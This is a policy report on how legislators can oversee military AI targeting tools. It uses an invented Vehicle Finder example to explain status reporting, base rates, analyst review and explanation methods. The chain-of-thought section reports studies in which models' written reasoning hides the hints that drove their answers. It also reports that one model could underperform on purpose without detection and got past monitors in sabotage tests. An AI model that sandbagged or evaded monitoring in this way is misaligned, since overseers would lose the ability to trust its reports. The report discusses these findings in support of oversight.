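US law already requires both regular reports, such as the yearly weapon lists, and event-driven ones, such as waiver notices. Regular reports show gradual changes that might never trigger a notice, such as a tool spreading from one headquarters to five. But a yearly report can be eleven months out of date. Event-driven notices are faster, but they depend on officials deciding that something reportable has happened.

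It makes sense for the program office to send both a full report every year and a short notice within 30 days of any major change. The yearly report would list all the notices, or state that there were none, so that a committee could tell a year without major changes from one in which a notice went missing.

It is hard to decide which changes are major. Version numbers are a poor guide because the maker chooses them. Version 4.0 might be a new screen layout, while 3.2 might contain a retrained model. With some cloud services, the vendor can change the model without changing the product's name. The June memorandum from the White House says that no company should be able to materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, but it does not define "materially". If contracts enforce this policy, the Department should have a record of every material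 update, and overseers can ask to see it.

The report should list any change that could alter what the system does or make earlier evidence about it unreliable. Examples include retraining the model, adding a new type of target, connecting the system to a weapon, and removing a human check. A change in where the system is used can also count, since moving a tool from desert to forest could matter more than a software update. Fixing a typo in a menu would go in the maintenance log, which inspectors could read.

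Small losses can also add up over several updates. Suppose the program office must send a notice if an update lowers the share of vehicles the tool finds in the same test video by at least five percentage points. Six updates in a row could each lower it by one point without triggering a notice, for a total loss of six points. To prevent this, the office should compare each update with the version in its last full report. It should also withhold some of the test video from the maker, who might otherwise tune the tool to pass.

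### The fictional Vehicle Finder, version 3.2

Vehicle Finder is fictional, and every name, date and figure below is invented. The tool draws a box around anything in drone video that it classifies as a military vehicle, with a score for how strongly the object matches. An analyst watching the same video accepts or rejects each box. Accepted boxes go into intelligence reports, which strike planners may use. The tool does not control the drone or any weapon.

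The page for a legislator might read as follows.

**Vehicle Finder 3.2: status on 1 February 2027 (fictional)**

The committee is being asked to approve $6.5 million for fiscal year 2028 so that Central Command can expand Vehicle Finder from 40 analysts to 300. Many of the new users would work with night video, and nobody has tested this version on it. The committee could hold the money until that test is done.

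| Field | Status |
|---|---|
| Version and maker | Version 3.2, in use since 9 November 2026; made by Larkfield Analytics |
| Permitted uses | Finding military vehicles in drone video. Units may not use it to identify people or guide weapons. An error could contribute to a strike on civilians. |
| Human role | One analyst accepts or rejects every box. A second checks any box that staff want to use in planning a strike. |
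| Approval and legal review | The command's intelligence director approved version 3.2 on 2 November 2026. Lawyers reviewed version 3.0 on 14 May 2026 but have not reviewed 3.2. |
| Conditions tested | Daylight video of desert, farmland and towns. Results are attached, and the classified annex lists conditions in which the tool performs poorly. |
| Places and scale of use | One headquarters, 40 analysts, about 6,000 hours of video a month. The annex gives the areas covered and the number of boxes that contributed to strikes. |
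| Changes since last report | Version 3.2 replaced 3.0 and now also marks rocket launchers. The command notified the committee on 20 November 2026. |
| Waivers | None. Directive 3000.09 does not apply because the tool is not part of a weapon. |
| Incidents | One near miss, in December 2026. The tool marked a farm truck as a rocket launcher and the first analyst accepted it. The second rejected it, and no strike followed. |
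| Cost | $2.4 million in fiscal year 2026, from operations and maintenance |
| Open audit recommendations | In September 2026 the inspector general recommended saving the software version with every box. The command promised to do so by 30 June 2027. |

A legislator can learn more by reading several fields together. Version 3.2 introduced rocket launchers, the near miss involved a supposed rocket launcher, and lawyers last reviewed the tool before that change. The legislator could reasonably ask for a new legal review as well as a night test. Even after the expansion, the tool would have too few users to need an assessment under the 2026 act.

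An inspector would want the following file behind the page.

| Field | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Version and maker | The contract, installation logs, and a digital fingerprint showing that the installed files match the ones tested |
| Permitted uses | The signed order, the software's access settings, and a sample of searches that analysts ran |
| Human role | Shift rosters, training records, and a sample of decision records with the time analysts spent on each box |
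| Approval and legal review | The signed approval, the full legal memo, and any written objections |
| Conditions tested | The test plan, the video, the raw results, the scoring rules, and the name of whoever ran the test |
| Places and scale of use | The list of user accounts, usage logs, and strike files that cite the tool |
| Changes since last report | The maker's release notes, a description of new training data, the Department's approval of the update, and results for versions 3.0 and 3.2 on the same video |
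| Waivers | The legal reasoning for not applying the directive, and a diagram of every system that receives the tool's output |
| Incidents | The video of the farm truck, both analysts' statements, and all support requests and complaints about the tool |
| Cost | Invoices, contract changes, and payments from every account |
| Open audit recommendations | The audit, the command's reply, and proof of any work done so far |

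The inspector should get some of this evidence from people who did not write the report. Larkfield's invoices might show 55 paid accounts when the page lists 40 analysts. The usage logs would show whether the other 15 are unused licenses or belong to a second unit that nobody has reported.

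## Reporting test results so that the figures do not mislead

The status page for the fictional Vehicle Finder refers readers to an attachment for the test results. The tool's maker would probably prefer to put one figure on the page, such as "97.7% accurate". That figure could be correct, yet a legislator would learn very little from it about how often the tool is wrong in use. The numbers for Vehicle Finder are fictional, but the arithmetic is the same for any system that searches for something rare.

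### What an accuracy figure hides

In testing, Vehicle Finder examined 11,000 vehicles with these results:

| | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 200 | 1,150 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 9,800 | 9,850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all vehicles that the tool classified correctly. It flagged 950 military vehicles and ignored 9,800 civilian ones, so its accuracy was 97.7% (10,750 of 11,000). Most of that score comes from ignoring civilian vehicles. A broken tool that never flagged anything would still be 91% accurate on this test. The Department of Defense (2025) gives a more extreme example in a guidebook for testers, where a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

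Three other figures are more informative. Recall is the share of military vehicles that the tool finds, here 95%. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here 950 of 1,150, or 83%. The false-alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags, here 2%. Readers can easily confuse the false-alarm rate with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 17%. Both percentages are based on the same 200 mistakes, so a maker who wants to impress a committee has a reason to quote the 2%.

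The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI, requires test strategies to include accuracy, precision and recall, so a program office that follows it should have all three figures. The manual does not yet apply to generative AI, such as the language model in Maven, because test procedures for generative AI are less mature. These measures also do not fit summaries of intelligence reports well, because a summary can be partly right. The program office could instead have analysts compare a random sample of summaries with the original reports and count how many contain an invented claim or leave out an important one.

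### The base rate

Once in use, the hypothetical Vehicle Finder examines 100,000 vehicles, of which only 500 are military. As in the test, it flags 95% of the military vehicles, or 475, and 2% of the 99,500 civilian vehicles, or 1,990. So 475 of its 2,465 flags are correct, or 19%, compared with 83% in the test.

The tool recognizes vehicles as well as it did before, but the base rate, the share of real targets among everything a system examines, has changed. One vehicle in 11 was military in the test, compared with one in 200 in the field. With so many more civilian vehicles for each military one, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. Accuracy doesn't reveal this problem and even rises slightly, to 98.0%. The broken tool that never flags anything would now be more accurate than Vehicle Finder, at 99.5%.

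A test can reasonably include a high share of military vehicles, because at the field rate testers would need video of 200,000 vehicles to get 1,000 military ones. But the report should recalculate precision for the conditions in which units use the tool. Nobody will know the base rate exactly, so the report should give precision for a range of base rates. If 2,000 of the 100,000 vehicles were military, 49% of the flags would be right, but if only 100 were, fewer than 5% of the flags would be right.

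Staff can estimate the base rate by carefully reviewing a random sample of video, including footage in which the tool flagged nothing. The review also shows which vehicles the tool missed. Unlike false flags, which appear on an analyst's screen, these misses may not be recorded in the logs.

Precision also depends on a threshold that staff can change. Vehicle Finder flags only objects that score above it. At a lower threshold, the system finds more military vehicles but raises more false alarms. The table shows three possible thresholds for the same 100,000 vehicles.

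| Threshold | Recall and false-alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% and 10% | 495 | 9,950 | 5% |
| As tested | 95% and 2% | 475 | 1,990 | 19% |
| High | 80% and 0.2% | 400 | 199 | 67% |

No single detection threshold is best for every purpose. Staff looking for a missile launcher might accept thousands of false flags, while staff preparing a strike list should not. The Department of Defense warns that contracts can push a system toward the wrong threshold. For example, if a contractor's pay depends on how many chemical attacks a sensor detects, the sensor may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. A report should give the thresholds used in testing and in operation. Otherwise a maker could quote 99% recall at one threshold beside a 0.2% false-alarm rate at another.

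### What the analyst adds

False flags do less harm if an analyst checks every one, as a program office might point out, but how much less depends on how accurately the analysts check. If the analysts using the invented tool keep 95% of the true flags and reject 90% of the false ones, about 451 true and 199 false flags pass. About 69% of the flags that reach an intelligence report are then right, up from 19% before review.

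If the analysts are in a hurry and reject only 60% of the false flags, about 796 false flags pass, four times as many as before, and only 36% of the flags that pass are right. In both cases, the program office could truthfully report that a person had reviewed every flag.

A second check helps, but probably less than it seems to. If a second careful analyst reviewed everything the first had accepted, and their mistakes were unrelated, about 20 of the 199 false flags would remain. If both were in a hurry, about 318 would remain. In practice their mistakes are likely to be related, because the second analyst sees the same blurred truck, may rely on the machine's advice as the first did, and may know that a colleague has already accepted it.

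The share of flags that analysts accept is the easiest figure to get from the logs, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flags were right. A high share can reflect either haste or more accurate flags. Hurried analysts accept 51% of flags and careful ones accept 26%, but the careful analysts would accept 80% of the flags in the original test, because many more of those flags are right.

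A better method is to mix video with known contents into the analysts' ordinary work, without telling them which clips are tests, and count their correct decisions. The tests should cover busy shifts as well as quiet ones. In its guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends measuring workload and assessing training on typical users instead of engineers, contractors or hand-picked "golden" crews. It also acknowledges that measures of how well people and AI work together are still incomplete.

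Real analysts may have to work very fast. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people were presumably working at once, so these figures do not show how long anyone spent on each target. An overseer would need the time per target and the number of reviewers.

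A report should therefore give the share of true flags that analysts keep, the share of false flags they reject, the number of flags each analyst handles in an hour, and the typical time they spend on each one. It should also give the results of analysts working without the tool. A legislator deciding whether to pay for Vehicle Finder needs to know whether analysts do better with it than without it, which can't be learned by testing the software alone.

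### How little a clean record proves

Program offices like to report that a system has had no failures. How reassuring this is depends on the number of trials. If a system has no failures in 300 trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the commonly used 95% confidence level.

If the true failure rate were 1%, each trial would have a 99% chance of success, and the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99 raised to the 300th power, or about 5%. A clean record would then be unlikely but not very surprising. It would be even less likely at higher failure rates, so the test gives fairly good evidence against a rate of 2% or 5%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 1% from zero.

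When a test produces no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Thirty trials without a failure are consistent with a rate of up to about 10%, and 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%. Even 1% is a high rate for a tool that examines many vehicles. Suppose a new version of the fictional Vehicle Finder raised no false alarms on 300 civilian vehicles. Its true false alarm rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate it would wrongly flag 995 of the 99,500 civilian vehicles in the field.

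This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred frames of the same parked truck amount to little more than one trial, so a report should count separate vehicles and flights. A field record with no failures can be weaker evidence than a test with no failures, because a failure in the field is recorded only if somebody notices it.

Small samples can also mislead when there are some failures. Finding 950 of 1,000 vehicles and finding 19 of 20 both give a recall of 95%, but the first result suggests a true rate of roughly 93% to 96%, while the second is consistent with anything from about 75% to nearly 100%. If a report gives the counts as well as the percentage, readers can see how large the sample was.

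### New versions and new terrain

Even a large test only describes the version and conditions that the testers used. The overall figures for the hypothetical Vehicle Finder combine three kinds of terrain:

| Terrain | Military vehicles found | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 679 of 700 (97%) | 40 of 5,000 (0.8%) |
| Farmland | 190 of 200 (95%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Towns | 81 of 100 (81%) | 100 of 2,000 (5%) |
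| All | 950 of 1,000 (95%) | 200 of 10,000 (2%) |

The overall 95% is so high mainly because most of the military vehicles were in the desert. If a unit used the tool only over towns, and 500 of 100,000 vehicles were military, it would raise about 405 true flags and 4,975 false ones, so fewer than 8% of its flags would be right. That estimate is uncertain because testers had only 100 military vehicles in towns, and the true recall there could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. There is no estimate for night video.

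A model that learns to detect vehicles from example video may learn some patterns that have little to do with vehicles. If it was trained on video of vehicles on sand, it might partly rely on the sharp shadows they cast there, which would not help it under trees. Testers may not notice this if the test video has the same shadows. The Department of Defense warns that a model trained on unrepresentative data can appear effective when the test data are unrepresentative too. Even a dirty camera lens can make a model less effective.

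The Department of Defense tries to prevent misleading results by requiring an independent set of test data that testers do not share with developers. The data should represent real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. Overseers should ask whether the reported figures come from this set or from the developer's own test data.

A new version needs its own test results even if the terrain stays the same. Suppose version 3.3 of the invented tool finds 960 of the same 1,000 military vehicles, ten more than version 3.2. It could have found 40 more vehicles but missed 30 that version 3.2 had found. If those 30 were all rocket launchers, the new version might be worse at its most important task. Overall recall would still rise, so a rule that requires a notice only when recall falls would not apply. The report should break the comparison down by type of vehicle.

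Coons and Reed propose to require testing after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. If their bill passes with its exception for "substantially similar" variants, an overseer should ask for the comparison that led officials to call a variant similar.

A tool's performance can also change without a software update. An enemy may repaint its trucks, or farmers may buy a new truck model that looks like a military one. Testers call this drift, and the Department's manual requires a plan for monitoring it. A status report should give the date when staff last measured the tool's performance in the field. Otherwise a reader might mistake a two-year-old test result for a current one.

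### Published figures for real systems

The public has very few figures for judging real military systems. The best known come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that Maven correctly identified objects in tests about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data came largely from deserts, and its success rate fell in other terrain.

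These figures are out of date because Maven has changed a lot since then, and its current version could be much better or, for some targets, worse. No newer comparison with human analysts appears to be public as of early December 2026. Even in 2024, the two percentages left out much of what a reader would need, including how often Maven flagged something harmless, what share of the objects were real targets, and how well analysts did when they used Maven. The last matters most because Maven is supposed to assist analysts, and a tool that finds fewer objects than they do could still help them if it finds different ones or works much faster.

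An older Air Force experiment shows how much the conditions matter. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental program that had learned to recognize a single missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above. It was right perhaps 25% of the time, although it reported about 90% confidence. This was one experiment, and recognition models have improved considerably since, but it is a good reason not to treat a system's confidence score as a measure of its performance.

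Recent public information about Maven mostly covers speed and scale, such as the 1,000 targets in 24 hours. A committee can't work out an error rate from that. An error rate of 1% would mean ten wrong targets out of 1,000, and 5% would mean fifty. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, adds that technical measures of a system may not correspond directly to its performance in operations. A committee should therefore ask for results from realistic exercises as well as from recorded video, in the classified annex if necessary.

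### Counts instead of percentages

Even complete figures can mislead if the reader has to combine them. Masters's *Behind the numbers* describes a survey of 101 British members of Parliament in the winter of 2021–22. It asked how likely they would be to have a virus if they tested positive on a test with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. Only 16% correctly answered that they did not have enough information. They also needed to know how common the virus was and how often the test missed it. The public did about as well, at 15%, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Heads or tails*. American legislators might do better or worse, but it would be unwise to give them a false-alarm rate and expect them to work out how likely an alarm is to be real.

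Psychologists have found that people interpret test results more easily when the figures are given as counts instead of probabilities. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave 60 students in Salzburg 15 problems in several versions. The usual version of one problem stated that a woman has a 1% probability of breast cancer, that a mammogram has an 80% probability of detecting it, and that a woman without cancer has a 9.6% probability of a positive result. The students had to work out the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

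In the version with counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Eight of those 10 get a positive result, as do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. The counts make the answer easier to see, because 8 of the 103 women with a positive result have cancer, or about 8%. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases with probabilities and 46% with counts. In a shorter version, which saved a step by giving them the total number of positive results, the shares were 28% and 50%. To be scored as correct, a student had to get the right answer and show a sound method.

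When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 other students statements such as "1% of women" in place of "a probability of 1%", these students reasoned correctly about as rarely as those given probabilities. A report should therefore start with one group of vehicles and follow them through each step, rather than just change "a 2% false-alarm probability" to "2% of civilian vehicles".

Later studies confirm that counts help, but the effect is often smaller. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a review of many experiments in which 24% of people solved problems stated as counts, compared with 4% for problems stated as probabilities. In the paper's own experiment, many people who failed had converted the counts back into probabilities. *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (Chapman and Liu, 2009) reports a study of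 342 college students in which counts mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

Experts can benefit from counts too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) found that physicians answered correctly 46% of the time when given counts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study in which 21% of 160 gynecologists got a mammogram problem right before training, and 87% did after learning to convert probabilities into counts. That larger gain came from a lesson, which committee members probably won't sit through before they read a report.

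Most of these people were solving textbook problems, and the studies did not test whether legislators make better decisions when reports use counts. The results still support a practical rule, which is to use counts and also do the sums. As *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* explains, performance falls sharply when a problem takes more than one step of arithmetic, even if each step is easy. A report on the fictional tool could put it this way:

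*Of every 100,000 vehicles that Vehicle Finder examines, we estimate that 500 are military. The tool flags 475 of these and misses 25. It also flags 1,990 civilian vehicles. After analysts check the flags, 451 military and 199 civilian vehicles remain. This means that about three in ten of the vehicles we report as military are civilian.*

Most legislators will remember the final sentence, so the report should state the assumptions behind it. The example assumes that the analysts are careful. If they were in a hurry, the figure would be more than six in ten.

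### Figures to report together

A report on any system that searches for targets should give these figures together, as counts wherever possible:

- the number of real targets that the system found and missed in testing
- the number of other objects that it examined and wrongly flagged
- the estimated base rate in the field, as a range, and the share of flags that would be right at each end of that range
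- the share of true flags that analysts keep and of false flags that they reject, with the time they spend on each
- the results of analysts working without the system
- the number of independent trials, with the highest failure rate that they still allow
- the version, threshold, date and conditions of the test, with separate results for each kind of terrain and target

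## Explaining a model's behavior to overseers without technical training

The counts in the previous section show that about three in ten of the vehicles the fictional Vehicle Finder reports as military are civilian. A legislator who learns this will probably want to know why. With conventional software, an engineer could look up the rule that caused a mistake, but Vehicle Finder has no written rules for recognizing vehicles.

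The tool's developers trained it on labeled pictures. A model like this starts with millions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns a picture's pixels into a score. A training program compares the scores with the labels and adjusts the weights a little at a time until most of the scores are right. Nobody decides what any one weight should mean, so an engineer could print out all of them and still be unable to explain why the tool flagged a farm truck.

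Training can also produce a model that gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a model to tell genuine photographs in online shopping reviews from AI-generated ones. It scored 0.9999 on a test where a perfect score is 1. But the genuine photographs were in one file format and the fakes in another, and the model had mostly learned to recognize the formats. When the researchers converted the fakes to the format of the genuine photographs, the score fell to 0.7254.

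### What an overseer may be asking

"Why did it do that?" can be a request for any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

| What the overseer wants to know | Question about the fictional Vehicle Finder | Evidence that can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The cause of one output | Why did the tool flag this farm truck? | The stored video and software version, and tests that change parts of the picture |
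| The general pattern of errors | Which civilian vehicles does it wrongly flag most often? | Test results for each type of vehicle and terrain |
| The reason for trusting the system | Why does the command use it in planning strikes? | Independent tests, field checks, and results with and without the tool |
| The person responsible | Who approved the tool, and who accepted this flag? | The signed approval and the record of the decision |

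Officials can easily answer a different question from the one a member asked. If a member asks why Vehicle Finder flagged a particular farm truck, an official might reply that it finds 95% of military vehicles. That may be a reason to trust the tool, but it does not explain the flag. Likewise, House Democrats could not learn from even a complete technical account of Maven whether anyone had verified the school in Minab as a target.

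Most technical explanation methods deal with the cause of a single output. Some can also help find patterns of error, but none can identify who is responsible.

### Heat maps

A heat map colors the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a model's output. Some methods calculate how much the model's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Others cover one patch of the picture at a time and measure how far the score falls. For the farm truck, a heat map might show a red glow over the trailer. Heat maps are easy to read, but even a convincing one may have little to do with how the model produced its output.

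In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several popular methods for making heat maps. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and checked whether the heat maps changed. They also compared maps from normal models with maps from models trained on shuffled labels, which had nothing real to learn. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many of the weights were random. Some other methods' maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had scrambled much of the model.

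The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and uses neither the model nor its training data. A truck on a plain road has strong outlines, so such a map will seem to highlight the right thing whatever the model is doing.

Two other methods, simple gradient maps and GradCAM, passed. This shows that their maps depend on the model, but not that the highlighted parts caused the output. Kuturin and colleagues tested for causation more directly by deleting the highlighted regions and measuring whether the detector's score changed more than when they deleted random regions. Of 17 kinds of map, 12 beat random deletion on photographs partly edited by AI, and 8 did on photographs generated entirely by AI. No version of GradCAM beat random deletion. With an earlier detector that missed almost all the edits, no map beat chance. A method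 that works on one model may therefore fail on another, so a program office that wants to use heat maps should test them on its own system.

Overseers would most like a heat map to reveal problems that nobody suspected. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading features in training pictures and checked whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for features that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some heat maps also pointed to planted features that the model did not use.

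Some evidence is more positive. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), heat maps clearly showed that a model for recognizing smiles relied on a watermark. But a bold watermark is about the easiest case, because it is visible in the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a model that learned to rely on a patch in its training pictures and then misread a picture without one. A heat map of the misread picture could not reveal the cause, because the patch was not there.

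Even an accurate heat map shows only which parts of an image influenced the model's output. Red over a trailer could mean that the model responded to its shape, its length or its shadow. Program offices should treat heat maps as suggestions for what to test next, and be wary of presenting them to a committee as findings.

### Models that people can read

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that developers should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and instead use models that people can understand. She reasoned that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also disputed the common belief that understandable models are less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful items such as a person's age.

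In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used a readable model to predict apartment prices in New York. One version had only two inputs, floor area and number of bathrooms, and added $350,000 for each bathroom. A reader without technical training can see why this model would overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

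The main reply to Rudin is that images are different, because a single pixel of drone video means nothing by itself and nobody has found a short list of rules that recognizes trucks as well as a trained network does. Rudin and her colleagues have built image models that compare parts of a picture with examples from training. This makes the models' output easier to follow, but the comparisons still depend on learned weights.

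Her argument is stronger for decision-support systems that rank targets using a table of facts, such as when someone last confirmed a building's use. An overseer could reasonably ask whether the developers tried a readable model and how much less accurate it was. If a vendor presents a simple set of rules, the overseer should also ask whether the system uses those rules to make its decisions or whether they only approximate a more complicated model.

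### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that this text can leave out or misstate what produced the answer, even though it comes from the system itself and is in plain English that a legislator can read. They describe an experiment in which researchers traced the internal calculations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, as it added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a memorized table of approximate sums. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

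In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested written reasoning more systematically by adding hints, such as "the answer is C", to multiple-choice questions and examining cases where the hint had influenced the answer. According to Barez and colleagues, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint.

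Suppose a model is analyzing intelligence, and an officer's note in the prompt calls a building a barracks. The model agrees and writes three paragraphs about fences and parked trucks. A reader could not tell from those paragraphs whether the model based its conclusion on the note alone.

Both models Anthropic tested are now old. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test 41,832 times on 12 models whose weights are public. When a hint influenced the answer, the worst model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases and the best model's in 89.9%. The rate depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. These rates are approximate, because different ways of scoring the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

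Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning that models produce before answering, but in only 28.6% of the answers that users normally read. An inspector should therefore ask for the stored reasoning as well as the final answer.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's written reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model was given, since it may still contain steps that the model used. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with hints can overstate the problem, but they consider any notable amount of unfaithful reasoning dangerous.

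Readers also have trouble telling which steps in a model's reasoning mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had small models solve math problems, then restarted the reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often it led to the same answer. In one solution, two similar sentences each raised the possibility of an error, but only one affected the outcome, increasing the chance of reaching the same answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models trying to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the restarts revealed.

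Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, reported that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text and reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning.

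Several outside experts told Fortune (2026) they were more worried that other companies might copy and extend Astra's design, which reuses parts of the network in a loop, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

The model's reasoning is still worth storing because it can expose a misread document or a false assumption. Barez and colleagues recommend using it for communication and monitoring, as long as people verify it before relying on it as an explanation. One way to verify it is to remove a fact it cites and see whether the answer changes.

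### Changing one feature and counting the effect

The same approach works for any system and does not require testers to look inside the model. They change one thing in the input, leave the rest alone, and count how often the output changes. Kuturin and colleagues used this method to show that their model relied on file formats.

Testers first need to identify a cue that might be causing the errors, and they can often find one in results they already have. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for checking models that classify text, compares how often a model wrongly gives a label when a cue is present and when it is absent. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 civilian vehicles in the fictional Vehicle Finder's test were trucks with trailers. The tool wrongly flagged 120 of the trucks with trailers, or 6%, but only 80 of the other 8,000 vehicles, or 1%. This gives testers good reason to suspect trailers,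 but it does not prove that trailers cause false alarms, because trucks with trailers might be more common in towns, where the tool does worse anyway.

The testers therefore take 100 of the 120 wrongly flagged trucks and cover the trailer in each picture with a gray patch. The flag disappears in 70 cases. They then uncover the trailers and cover the cabs instead, and the flag disappears in 5. A report could state the result like this:

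*We tested 100 civilian trucks with trailers that the tool had wrongly flagged. Hiding the trailer removed the flag from 70 of them. Hiding the cab removed it from 5.*

A program office might prefer a stronger sentence:

*The tool mistakes civilian trucks for military vehicles because of their trailers.*

The test does not support this. A trailer is usually larger than a cab, so the flag might have disappeared because the patch covered more of the truck. A truck with a gray rectangle across it is also unlike anything in the training pictures, which is why, as Kuturin and colleagues note, tests that delete part of a picture are open to question. Even if the flag does depend on the trailer, the tool might be reacting to the length of the whole vehicle.

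The stronger sentence also covers too many trucks. When the testers hid the trailers, the tool still flagged 30 of the 100 trucks, so something else was enough to keep the flag on them. The tool correctly ignored 1,880 other trucks with trailers, so a trailer alone does not usually trigger a flag. In the original test, 80 of the 200 false alarms did not involve a truck with a trailer. If hiding the trailer cleared the flag for 70% of all 120 wrongly flagged trucks with trailers, it would remove 84 of the 200 false alarms, or 42%.

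More tests could rule out some of these possibilities. Suppose that covering an equally large area of road removes the flag from only 4 of the 100 trucks, while replacing the trailer with realistic background removes it from 66. Suppose also that digitally adding trailers to 100 trucks the tool had ignored produces 9 new flags. The program office could then reasonably report that trailers make false alarms more likely. Filming the same trucks with and without trailers would be an even better test, but it would take longer.

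The command could act on this result without knowing exactly what the model has learned. It could require a second analyst to check every flagged truck with a trailer, or ask the maker to retrain the tool with more pictures of civilian trailers. After retraining, testers should repeat the whole exercise, because a fix can replace one shortcut with another. Kuturin and colleagues first tried to repair their model by converting only the fake photographs to the other file format. The new model scored 0.9976 on converted files but detected only 24.7% of fakes in their original format.

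### Whether explanations improve people's judgment

An explanation is supposed to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. In the largest experiments, it mostly failed to do so.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments in which a model predicted apartment prices. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some participants could see how the model calculated them. People who saw the simple two-factor calculation were better at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its good predictions any more closely. When the model badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the calculation corrected the price less than people who could not.

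The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. In their last experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the harm from seeing the calculation nearly disappeared. People who saw the calculation also corrected mistakes better in an experiment where they estimated each price before seeing the model.

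In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested 1,626 people on three tasks with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. When judging whether beer reviews were positive, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. The exception was book reviews, where people with explanations did somewhat better when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes were easy to spot.

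These participants were ordinary people doing low-stakes tasks online, and trained officers might behave differently. Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured both in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and were told it came from either an AI or a human analyst. After seeing the advice, they could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

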